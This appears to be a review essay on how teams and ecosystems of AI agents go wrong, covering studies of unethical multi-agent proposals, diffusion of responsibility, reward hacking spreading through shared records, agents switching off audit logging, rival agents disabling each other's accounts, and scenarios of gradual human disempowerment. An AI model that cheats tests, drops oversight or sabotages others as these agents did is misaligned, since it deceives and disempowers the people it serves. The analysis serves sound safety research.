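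A team that does harm may have no bad agent in it. Assuming that there must be one is a natural mistake, called the fallacy of division. The same fallacy can mislead us about teams that behave well. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a writing system in which one agent drafts a text, a second checks the facts against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Given an impossible task, the system first tried to fabricate the result, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives. This is a single example, but it illustrates how a reliable team can have unreliable members.

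There is one more inference to avoid, from a bad result to a bad goal. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, so harm alone doesn't establish that a system was misaligned. When a team behaves worse than its members would alone, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **A group goal.** The team is a group agent that pursues something its principals don't want. We would expect the goal to survive changes in how the team works and to show up in new situations.
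- **An organisational failure.** The way the team divides and combines its work loses something that the members would have preserved. Reorganising the same members should then solve the problem.
- **An individual fault.** The members already had a tendency to misbehave, and the company of other agents brings it out. A lone agent with the same information should then misbehave too, and a better model should not.

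### Teams that are more effective and less ethical

Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that had led to enforcement action by US federal agencies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months, and its data show that it earns most from lower-income and minority customers who keep refinancing and paying late fees. In the teams, agents playing managers, specialists and interns discussed each job by email, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion, so role-playing is less likely to explain the results. The other two tasks were the sepsis program and a news recommender that should attract as many views as possible without spreading misinformation.

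Seven AI models graded the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics grade measured how well a proposal followed principles from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The researchers could score the two software tasks without these graders by running the programs and counting missed sepsis cases or misleading articles.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher for ethics. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more jobs, and refusals get very high ethics grades. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

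AI graders might prefer cautious language, so Shen and colleagues also recruited people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know which system had written each proposal, and they judged what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. The two sets of ratings correlated moderately, at 0.57. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much the raters would have agreed.

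The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, mostly did not. Second, when an agent objected or refused to take part, the others often stopped emailing it and carried on without it.

To see how much the second habit can matter, suppose that a model refuses a certain job 80% of the time, and that a team of ten drops every member that refuses. If the members decide independently, at least one will be willing in 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of cases, so the team would usually do a job that each member would usually refuse. Copies of one model tend to decide alike, so the real figure would be lower, but it would fall to 20% only if they always decided the same way.

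In the news recommender example, no agent seems to have chosen the bad result. One agent wrote in the documentation that the system should minimise the spread of misinformation. Another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misinformation they seemed to contain. Of the 50 articles in the resulting list, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The code sorted articles by "priority", so its author may have thought the list was for people who check articles rather than people who read them. A single agent could also make this mistake, but it would see both the documentation and the code.

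These are mainly organisational failures. Dropping the objectors looks a little like a group protecting its goal, but the client set that goal, and individual agents decided whom to email. Nothing in the examples suggests that the team had a procedure for setting its own goals.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. The table shows how far teams fell below single agents when ethics scores run from 0 to 1:

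| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis program | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but stayed the same on the recommender, where single agents and teams improved by the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send each other properly formatted emails. Varying the teams made less difference than changing the model. Across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, proposals changed little with the team's structure.

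Shen and colleagues conclude only that, in some realistic situations, a model follows its developer's specification when working alone but not when working as part of an organisation. They don't claim to measure whether the teams are ethical more broadly. Großmann adds that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. This is a fair point, because Opus 4.1 wrote some harmful proposals on its own. The experiments therefore show only that good behaviour in tests of one agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a team.

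We could define an aligned agent as one that does its part to prevent harm whichever agents it works with, including by checking what they have done. Teams of aligned agents would then be aligned much more often, although even well-meaning agents can misunderstand each other. But a developer could no longer establish that a model is aligned by testing it in isolation.

### Diffusion of responsibility

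People are often less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each expects someone else to act. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the consultancy experiments, looked for the same pattern in AI teams. They ran the sepsis and recommender tasks with five Claude models, usually about 30 times for each model and type of team.

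The basic team is the software team from our test cases. The safety score for the sepsis task is the percentage of sepsis cases that the program catches. For the recommender, it is the percentage of recommended articles that are not misinformation. Teams scored lower than single agents by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
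| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability, or even from how a team of the same model behaved on another task.

The scores need interpretation because a team that catches fewer cases usually saves more money, which the client also wanted. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because, they argue, it shows what a fully informed, aligned decision-maker would do. This is reasonable, since a missed case is fatal according to the task description, but the gap between the team and the single agent reflects a different trade-off between catching cases and saving money, not simply a broken rule.

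To measure diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and answer questions about each run. The questions covered whether any agent tested the complete program on real data and whether any agent noticed that the program was missing sepsis patients. If one did notice, Sonnet also had to judge whether an agent tried to fix the problem, said that someone else should fix it, or argued that it didn't need fixing. Sonnet had to support every "yes" with a quotation. Agents in Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed.

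The researchers then checked how much of the gap these differences could explain. They started with the average advantage of a single agent over a team, after allowing for differences between the models. They then compared runs that were also alike in testing, in noticing harm and in trying to fix it, adding one factor at a time:

| Factors held equal | Single agent's remaining advantage |
|---|---|
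| Model only | 24.1 points |
| Also whether any agent tested the program | 18.4 points |
| Also whether any agent noticed harm | 16.8 points |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together, the three behaviours account for (24.1 − 3.9)/24.1 = 84% of the gap. This is strong evidence for diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, but it doesn't quite prove that diffusion causes the gap. The researchers randomly assigned team types, but they couldn't assign agents to notice harm or fix it. Sonnet also had each run's final result when it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgments.

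On the recommender task, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, a share that is not statistically significant, so something else must explain most of the gap. Agents noticed harm in only about 7% of the basic teams' runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

The researchers tried many obvious remedies. They had coders review each other's work, gave each coder its own reviewer, and had the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably work either, perhaps because each could still leave the checking to the others.

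Making one coder responsible for safety and allowing it to change any file worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the average safety score by 31.8 points, more than replacing the team with a single agent did. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It did not make agents more likely to test the program or notice harm, and the researchers think it encouraged more cautious choices. On the recommender task, the combination brought teams close to single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

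The sepsis result is a clear case of organisational failure. The safety lead runs on the same model as the other coders, so the model was able and willing to fix the problem once it had the job and the authority. If the team were a group agent determined to save money, we might expect the other coders to undo the lead's changes, but Srinivasan and colleagues don't report this. However, they used only one detection target and one cost limit, so their results can't rule out that the team had a stable goal of its own.

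The individual coders aren't obviously at fault. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work whenever it disagrees could be dangerous too. Keeping to one's own module is sensible, but it becomes harmful when nobody is assigned to check the whole system.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told it not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty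 test.

Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would mark code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

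Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, it spread quickly. Of the agents that saw one, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A problem that tempted one agent might have tempted its teammates anyway, so Vaid also planted the same cheat in many records and varied what agents learned about it:

- When the cheat appeared as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it. When it appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 did.
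- When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission, and some mentioned this in their reasoning. The cheat also shows them how to do it, which would explain why they copied it even after the reviewer had rejected it.

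These results point mostly to a fault in individual agents. The sentence about acceptance was enough to make many agents cheat when working alone, and agents copied what they took to be their own earlier cheat almost as often as a teammate's. The fault also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Other agents matter because they are an efficient way to give both permission and a method to a model that is inclined to cheat.

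The network also affects how far the cheating spreads. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, rising to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated after three rounds. The timing of warnings also mattered in a separate experiment with small teams, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one.

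Cheating can spread from agent to agent through a network that has no goal of its own. When Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. If the network had been a group agent with the goal of passing tests by any means, we would have expected it to cheat again. Within a single conversation, however, cheating could persist. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

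Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face also cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, though they had much more freedom than Vaid's agents. Vaid's experiments make it more plausible that such reasons actually influence agents, because Vaid could change the record's contents and keep everything else the same.

### Violations that survive the loss of any one message

When several agents have influenced a decision, it can be hard to find out whose message mattered. Chidichimo does this by deleting messages and asking the deciding agent again. Let *M* be all the messages that the agent has read, and let *h*(*S*) measure how strongly it favours breaking a rule when it sees only the messages in *S*. Technically, *h* is the logarithm of the odds of the violation against an alternative action, limited to values between 0 and 4. Each message *i* then has two scores:

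necessity of *i* = *h*(*M*) − *h*(*M* without *i*)

sufficiency of *i* = *h*(*i* alone) − *h*(no messages)

Suppose that there are only two messages, A and B, and that the agent doesn't favour the violation without them. The same final decision can then come about in different ways:

| Type of support | *h*(A alone) | *h*(B alone) | *h*(A and B) | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
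| Single | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Redundant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the redundant case, deleting either message alone has no effect, but deleting both prevents the violation. An investigator who tested each message separately and concluded that the messages made no difference would commit the fallacy of composition.

Redundancy was common. Chidichimo had agents exchange maintenance and test reports before configuring their software. A rule required them to keep audit logging on, but they switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Of the 485 violations that qualified for analysis, 61% had redundant support and 5% had joint support. In the redundant cases, the agents still violated the rule 93% of the time when the message with the highest necessity was deleted.

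Deleting well-chosen groups of messages worked much better. With an average of 2.7 messages deleted, the violation rate over all 485 cases fell from 98% to 9%. The agents also made the right decision about whether to deploy the software 79% of the time, up from 20%.

Deleting any one message didn't prevent the violation in these conversations, because other messages already gave similar support. A group pursuing a goal could produce the same result, since an agent with a goal often looks for another route when one is blocked. To show that the group was pursuing a goal, we would have to delete a message and see whether other agents replaced it. Chidichimo reran only the deciding agent, on a transcript that the others could no longer change, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a group goal.

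The results fit both individual fault and organisational failure. One agent broke a rule it had been given, and the exchange of reports kept giving it reasons to. The agents broke the rule in 40% of decisions when they had an incentive to and in 13% under neutral conditions, so their individual motives also mattered. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model than today's best. In a second task, where agents had to verify requests before approving them, they never broke the rule in 1,800 decisions.

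Good decisions can have the same kind of support. Chidichimo applied the method to recorded games of *Among Us*, in which players try to identify hidden impostors. Where an agent had correctly voted against an impostor, deleting the selected information reduced that vote from 92% to 54%. The method can show what supports a decision, but someone still has to judge whether the decision is bad.

### From teams to ecosystems

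Most of these experiments involved cooperative teams. The agents shared a task or at least a problem, usually ran on the same model, and worked in a system that researchers had designed. An AI ecosystem has many owners and many tasks, so the results only partly apply to it.

Diffusion of responsibility is the least likely to carry over unchanged, because it requires a responsibility that the members share. In the software team, all nine agents were building one program with one detection target. In the trading market, nobody had asked the agents to keep the market stable, so no agent could leave that job to the others. The market might still go badly wrong for other reasons.

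Imitation requires much less organisation. Agents with different owners can copy each other if they can see what has worked, for example in public code. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied an even simpler form of influence among agents with no common task. They repeatedly picked one agent from a population, told it which of two opinions each of the others held, and asked for its own. If *m* is the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold opinion B, an agent chooses A with a probability of about

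*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *b*)) + 1]

Here β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and *b* is their own bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. In a large population, opinion settles where *m* = tanh(β(*m* + *b*)), which can have more than one stable solution. If β = 2 and *b* = 0.1, a population that starts evenly divided ends up almost entirely on A, which the agents prefer. But if nearly all of them start on B, about 97% stay there. They would return to A only if *b* were above roughly 0.27.

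De Marzo and colleagues tested 100 pairs of opinions with the model Gemma 3 27B, and more than 60% of the pairs allowed a population to get stuck in this way. In one case, they added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a population of 50. The 50 switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the newcomers. Each agent simply follows the majority, so the population can keep its view without having a goal of doing so. "Misaligned" here means only that the agents settled on the opposite of their default opinion, which may or may not have been the better one.

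In a real ecosystem, agents may also want incompatible things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first, but they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to disable each other's accounts and write programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled, but 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

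The three copies were far from being a group agent, because each was trying to defeat the others. Their conflict arose from incompatible instructions, but the sabotage looks more like a fault in the individual model, since a newer model usually made peace in the same situation. Improving individual models can therefore help in an ecosystem, as it did with Vaid's cheating agents.

Organisational failures are harder to correct when different organisations run the agents. The safety lead in the software team could open and change any file, whoever had written it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no organisation can evaluate a system alone if others operate parts of it. A company could appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but that agent would have no authority over anyone else's.

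## Harmful processes that no agent intends

An ecosystem of AI systems could do great harm even if nothing in it aims at harm. On this view, competition and incentives can push the systems towards a bad result as reliably as an agent with bad goals would, much as drivers' separate choices produce a traffic jam every evening. People who hold this view can expect a catastrophe even if they agree with the sceptics that an ecosystem is never an agent.

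### Invisible-hand explanations

An invisible-hand explanation shows how a social pattern results from what many people do, although none of them designed it. The name comes from Adam Smith, and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed this kind of explanation in *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978). Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* adds that such patterns can look like the work of a single all-knowing mind.

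The economist Carl Menger explained how money could arise without anyone deciding to introduce it. Without money, a farmer who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants grain. He can trade more easily by accepting something that many other people will take, such as silver, even if he has no use for it. Everyone who does this makes silver a little easier to trade, which gives the next person more reason to accept it. Eventually the whole region uses silver as money.

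Ullmann-Margalit distinguished two forms of invisible-hand explanation. An *aggregate* explanation, like Menger's, adds up many people's actions to show how a pattern arises. A *functional-evolutionary* explanation shows why a pattern lasts. For example, a custom for settling disputes might be common today because villages that had it outlasted those that didn't. Such an explanation needs a mechanism, like the failure of the other villages, because many useful things don't exist, so the custom's usefulness alone can't explain why it does.

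Curren, in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, argues that aggregate explanations can't do everything Ullmann-Margalit wanted from them. Curren separates explanations of how a pattern actually came about from explanations of a system's general disposition to produce it. For AI, this means that a plausible account of how one ecosystem went wrong doesn't show that ecosystems tend to go wrong.

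### The production web

The best-known story of this kind comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021). Critch defines a *robust agent-agnostic process* as one that tends to run its course regardless of which agents carry out which steps. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, the person in front may change several times, and if you distract one friend, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it might even be easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's.

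Critch's main example is the *production web*, which develops as follows:

1. Researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing companies turn it into management software, and managers find that it can do almost all of their jobs.
2. Companies that automate their decisions work faster, and the others fall behind. Nearly every industry adopts the software.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other. With robotic manufacturers, they can eventually operate without any input from outside.
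4. One of them builds software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced most of the companies' workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Auditors lose the paper trail, and even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people.
6. Goods are very cheap, so nobody can persuade a court that consumers are suffering.
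7. People finally agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and can't stop them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated organisations trade in a new digital currency, and the same end comes within a few years.

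Critch thinks all the versions end alike because of competitive pressure to produce. This pressure acts as a control loop, because it rewards faster methods and eliminates slower ones, including human workers. We could describe the outcome as many agents together destroying humanity, or as competition gradually excluding humans from control. Critch considers both correct and useful for different purposes. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference for human survival, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to compete.

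Critch declines to call such processes agents because the label would cause more confusion than it was worth. For readers who disagree, the post offers an informal test, which counts a process as an agent if its boundary cuts across its members' boundaries and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The walk to the restaurant may well pass. This test is much weaker than List's conditions because it doesn't require a process to represent the world or have goals.

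The versions are meant to show a general tendency, but they are weak evidence of it because one person wrote them all with the same ending in mind. One reader objected that the stories also assume a very efficient economy. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against a product.

### Which decision is misaligned?

Commenters on Critch's post argued at length about whether the production web needs a new explanation. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, in which AI systems don't serve their owners. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, raised a similar objection, asking why shareholders would end up with nothing if each company's AI were aligned with them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would warn the board about the approaching disaster and,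 when food and oxygen ran short, would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity.

Christiano also asked which agent is supposed to have the goal of maximising production. Individual AI systems might have it, because people who valued production as a means handed control to systems that value it for its own sake. That would be the usual kind of misalignment. Or a new agent might have formed across many companies, in which case Critch should explain how it arose.

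An invisible-hand theorist has a third answer, that nothing has the goal of maximising production. "The web maximises production" only summarises which companies survive. But Christiano noticed a gap in this answer. Competition selects companies that produce a lot, whatever their reasons, so a company that produces efficiently and then gives the proceeds to its owners can survive as well as one that produces for the sake of producing. Competition might therefore explain how much the web produces without explaining why people get none of it.

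Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is dangerous to treat "almost perfectly aligned" as "aligned". Raised to the millionth power, 1 is still 1, but 0.9999 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The comparison works only if small faults multiply, and they may not if a board can correct its AI after each mistake.

This is why Critch's other reply, that the companies fail to bargain, is more important. At first, each company's automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to manage without them. Even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes that all of them would stop giving up these meetings, but they never reach an agreement.

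Suppose that two rival boards each decide whether to keep the meetings, and that the results are worth the following to our board:

| | The rival keeps its meetings | The rival drops its meetings |
|---|---|---|
| We keep ours | 3 | 0 |
| We drop ours | 4 | 1 |

Our board gets 1 more by dropping its meetings, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both drop their meetings and get 1 each, without either AI disobeying anyone. If both had kept their meetings, each would have got 3.

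Christiano did not accept that such an AI is only slightly misaligned. For Christiano, central examples of misalignment include a system that keeps its board content while drifting ever further from what the board really wants, and one that behaves well only when someone can check, while knowing that its other actions will kill its owners. This seems right about the end of the story, where the AI systems know that people are dying, but less clearly right about the early steps, where the AI has told the board about the risk and the board has accepted it. Critch's original text makes it harder to defend calling the AI only slightly misaligned, because the companies' "true objectives" are opaque products of training. When Christiano pointed out that this sounded like plain misalignment, Critch preferred "imperfectly aligned" but accepted the word.

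They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Critch expects companies that only want more resources to outcompete companies that also care about something else. Christiano thinks this would happen extremely slowly. Suppose that everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, spending the rest on human welfare. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, your share of it has changed by a factor of

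*G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

For *G* = 10,000 this is 0.69, so you have lost about a third of your share. Christiano's rough estimate was half. But if human oversight made your company grow half as fast as the rest, your share would be multiplied by 10,000^(−1/2), leaving you with 1% of what you had. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether protecting people takes a little money or slows a company down a lot. Another participant suggested that it depends on the same question. If a small team can check an AI in a couple of days, dropping the check is mostly a failure of institutions, but if checking requires much of the work that went into training the system, the technical problem was never solved.

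Critch's weakest claim is that the parts of each economy that maximise production would cooperate with each other better than the countries they belong to. Christiano asked why American manufacturers would share valuable methods with Chinese ones, since companies that gave their methods away would lose money and shrink. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it, but this is an ordinary bargain that other companies could also make. The failure to agree on slowing down is a better basis for the argument because it doesn't require such cooperation.

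### Misaligned economies, cultures and states

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that doesn't depend on a closed web of companies. They think people influence society partly through deliberate actions, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because society can't function without human work. We rarely notice the second kind of influence because we have never lived without it.

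In the United States, about 70% of economic output goes to consumers, and for over a century about 60% has paid for labour. Most people have money to buy coffee because someone needs their work. If AI systems do the work, producers lose their main reason to supply coffee rather than, say, more computers.

States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to countries funded by oil, whose governments need their citizens less and often listen to them less. A government with automated police would also not have to worry about officers refusing orders. In culture, harmful ideas have been limited because they need living people to spread them. An ideology that killed all its followers would die out with them, but AI systems could keep repeating it.

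Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems cannot be relied on to keep each other in check, because preserving human influence over one can reduce it over another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy coffee, but they now rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, which makes laws and attitudes more favourable to further automation.

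The drift can happen without any AI system planning a takeover, while each one does what its instructions specify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in armed forces, where a country that removed AI from its military would be at the mercy of its rivals, so it comes to rely on automated defence even though the AI never seized any power.

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and apply this definition to AI systems and to whole societies. A "misaligned economy" in this sense doesn't need to have goals, so it is a case of outcome misalignment.

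However, the argument has to be about people's interests, which can differ from what they want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes people's preferences. If AI-made films and companions persuaded almost everyone that they would rather have no say in how society is run, the definition, read literally, would count that society as well aligned, even though this is one of the outcomes the argument is meant to warn against.

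Some passages do involve goals, such as an extreme scenario in which AI-run states become "self-serving entities" that put their own survival first. On List's view a state can be a group agent, so this would be a familiar kind of collective with misaligned goals. The main argument doesn't rely on this scenario. It allows for companies and states to be agents, but doesn't require them to form a larger agent together.

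People can also depend on AI without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. A patient depends on a surgeon, for example, but can usually find another one. People can even lose control without anything else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If automated supply chains became so complex that no government could guarantee its citizens food, those governments would have lost control, but no AI would have gained it.

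### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either assume misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people (*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). He accepts that wages could disappear, but argues that income would then go to the owners of capital. These owners are humans, who can have AI systems invest for them and would still decide what the economy makes and which culture succeeds. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

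Kulveit replied that legal ownership is only as reliable as the state that enforces it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. Someone could own an AI company on paper and have just as little influence over it. Another commenter answered that English and French kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to those two. If AI systems take power that way, the scenario is the usual one of a violent takeover.

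Part of this dispute is about how bad the milder outcome would be. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that the problem is real but not by itself existential, because humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire ruled the Earth. Another reader called this disgusting. For most people, a world run by a few owners would clearly be outcome misalignment, whether or not it also counts as an existential catastrophe.

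Other critics think the scenario leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that it contains many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow them down. People who lose their jobs and influence usually organise, and politicians usually notice. This is a serious gap, because an invisible-hand explanation has to include the forces on both sides. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and they answer that companies would use their wealth to shape laws and opinion. That explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička thinks social conflict could reverse the trend or cause a sudden crisis of its own.

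### Would well-aligned AI advisers prevent it?

Carl Shulman argued against Critch in 2021 that if everyone had an honest and extremely capable AI adviser, people might ask whether they were about to lose control and what to do about it. A handful of governments control most of the world's economy, and they have regulated companies for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. Their advisers would tell them that an uncontrolled race would kill them too, and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt also doubts that the paper's scenario is plausible if aligning each AI with its designers' intentions requires almost no extra resources.

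Davidson adds that leaders deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the case of the two boards, suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and that a board that drops its meetings loses the other's cooperation for good. Keeping the meetings is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, and dropping them is worth 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so keeping them is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/3. But this assumes that the betrayed board can still retaliate. If one round without meetings gives a company an unbeatable lead, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it, and an honest adviser would have to tell the board this.

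One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks the main uncertainty is whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Brilliant AI diplomats might end an arms race. They might also compete to make the first irrevocable threat, or refuse to share power because they foresee that the deal would eventually weaken their side. A commenter in the 2021 discussion described how such threats could start a war, with two honest military AIs each recommending automatic retaliation. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be given that authority should be able to forecast the disaster. The adviser argument therefore depends on the AIs having good judgement about conflict as well as being honest.

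A participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack. If someone would rather not question a cherished belief, an AI adviser that respects this preference is working as intended, even if the person later regrets it. Developers could build advisers that make people wiser, but these would change their users' minds by design, which is risky if the developers have made a mistake.

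*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A pre-release test may find that no single answer can do much harm, but that finding may soon be out of date, because the system's past answers affect how much the user trusts it.

Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. Another co-author imagines a deal in which someone stays rich and powerful for a century and then leaves everything to an AI to do with as it pleases. Others might have to take similar deals to keep up.

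Good advisers would help most when the harm threatens people who hear the warning and can act on it. They would probably prevent many versions of the production web, because shareholders, regulators and heads of state all die at the end of that scenario. They would offer much less protection if ordinary people slowly lost influence in a way that left those in charge better off.

### Which predictions survive without an agent?

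We can't tell from the result alone whether an agent was responsible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats optimisation by a single agent and drift in a whole system as independent routes to the same end, in which people keep formal authority that no longer has any force. We have to look at how the ecosystem behaves along the way. The usual argument for catastrophe predicts that a capable misaligned agent will acquire resources, resist correction, deceive people and plan ahead. Competition among the members of an ecosystem can imitate some of this behaviour:

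| Behaviour | An agent made up of the whole ecosystem | Competition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Gathers what its plan requires | Members that reinvest grow |
| Resisting correction | Acts against a threat to the whole | New members fill the gaps; existing ones defend themselves |
| Deceiving | Misleads people to protect the whole | Misleading messages spread when they pay |
| Planning ahead | Accepts losses for a later benefit to the whole | Members plan only for themselves |

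**Acquiring resources** survives best. If some companies reinvest their profits and others don't, those that do will own a growing share of the economy, even if none of them wants power. But competition favours only behaviour that profits some member fairly soon. An agent planning to resist humans in ten years might buy remote power stations at a loss today, but a company that did this for the sake of the others would shrink in a competitive market.

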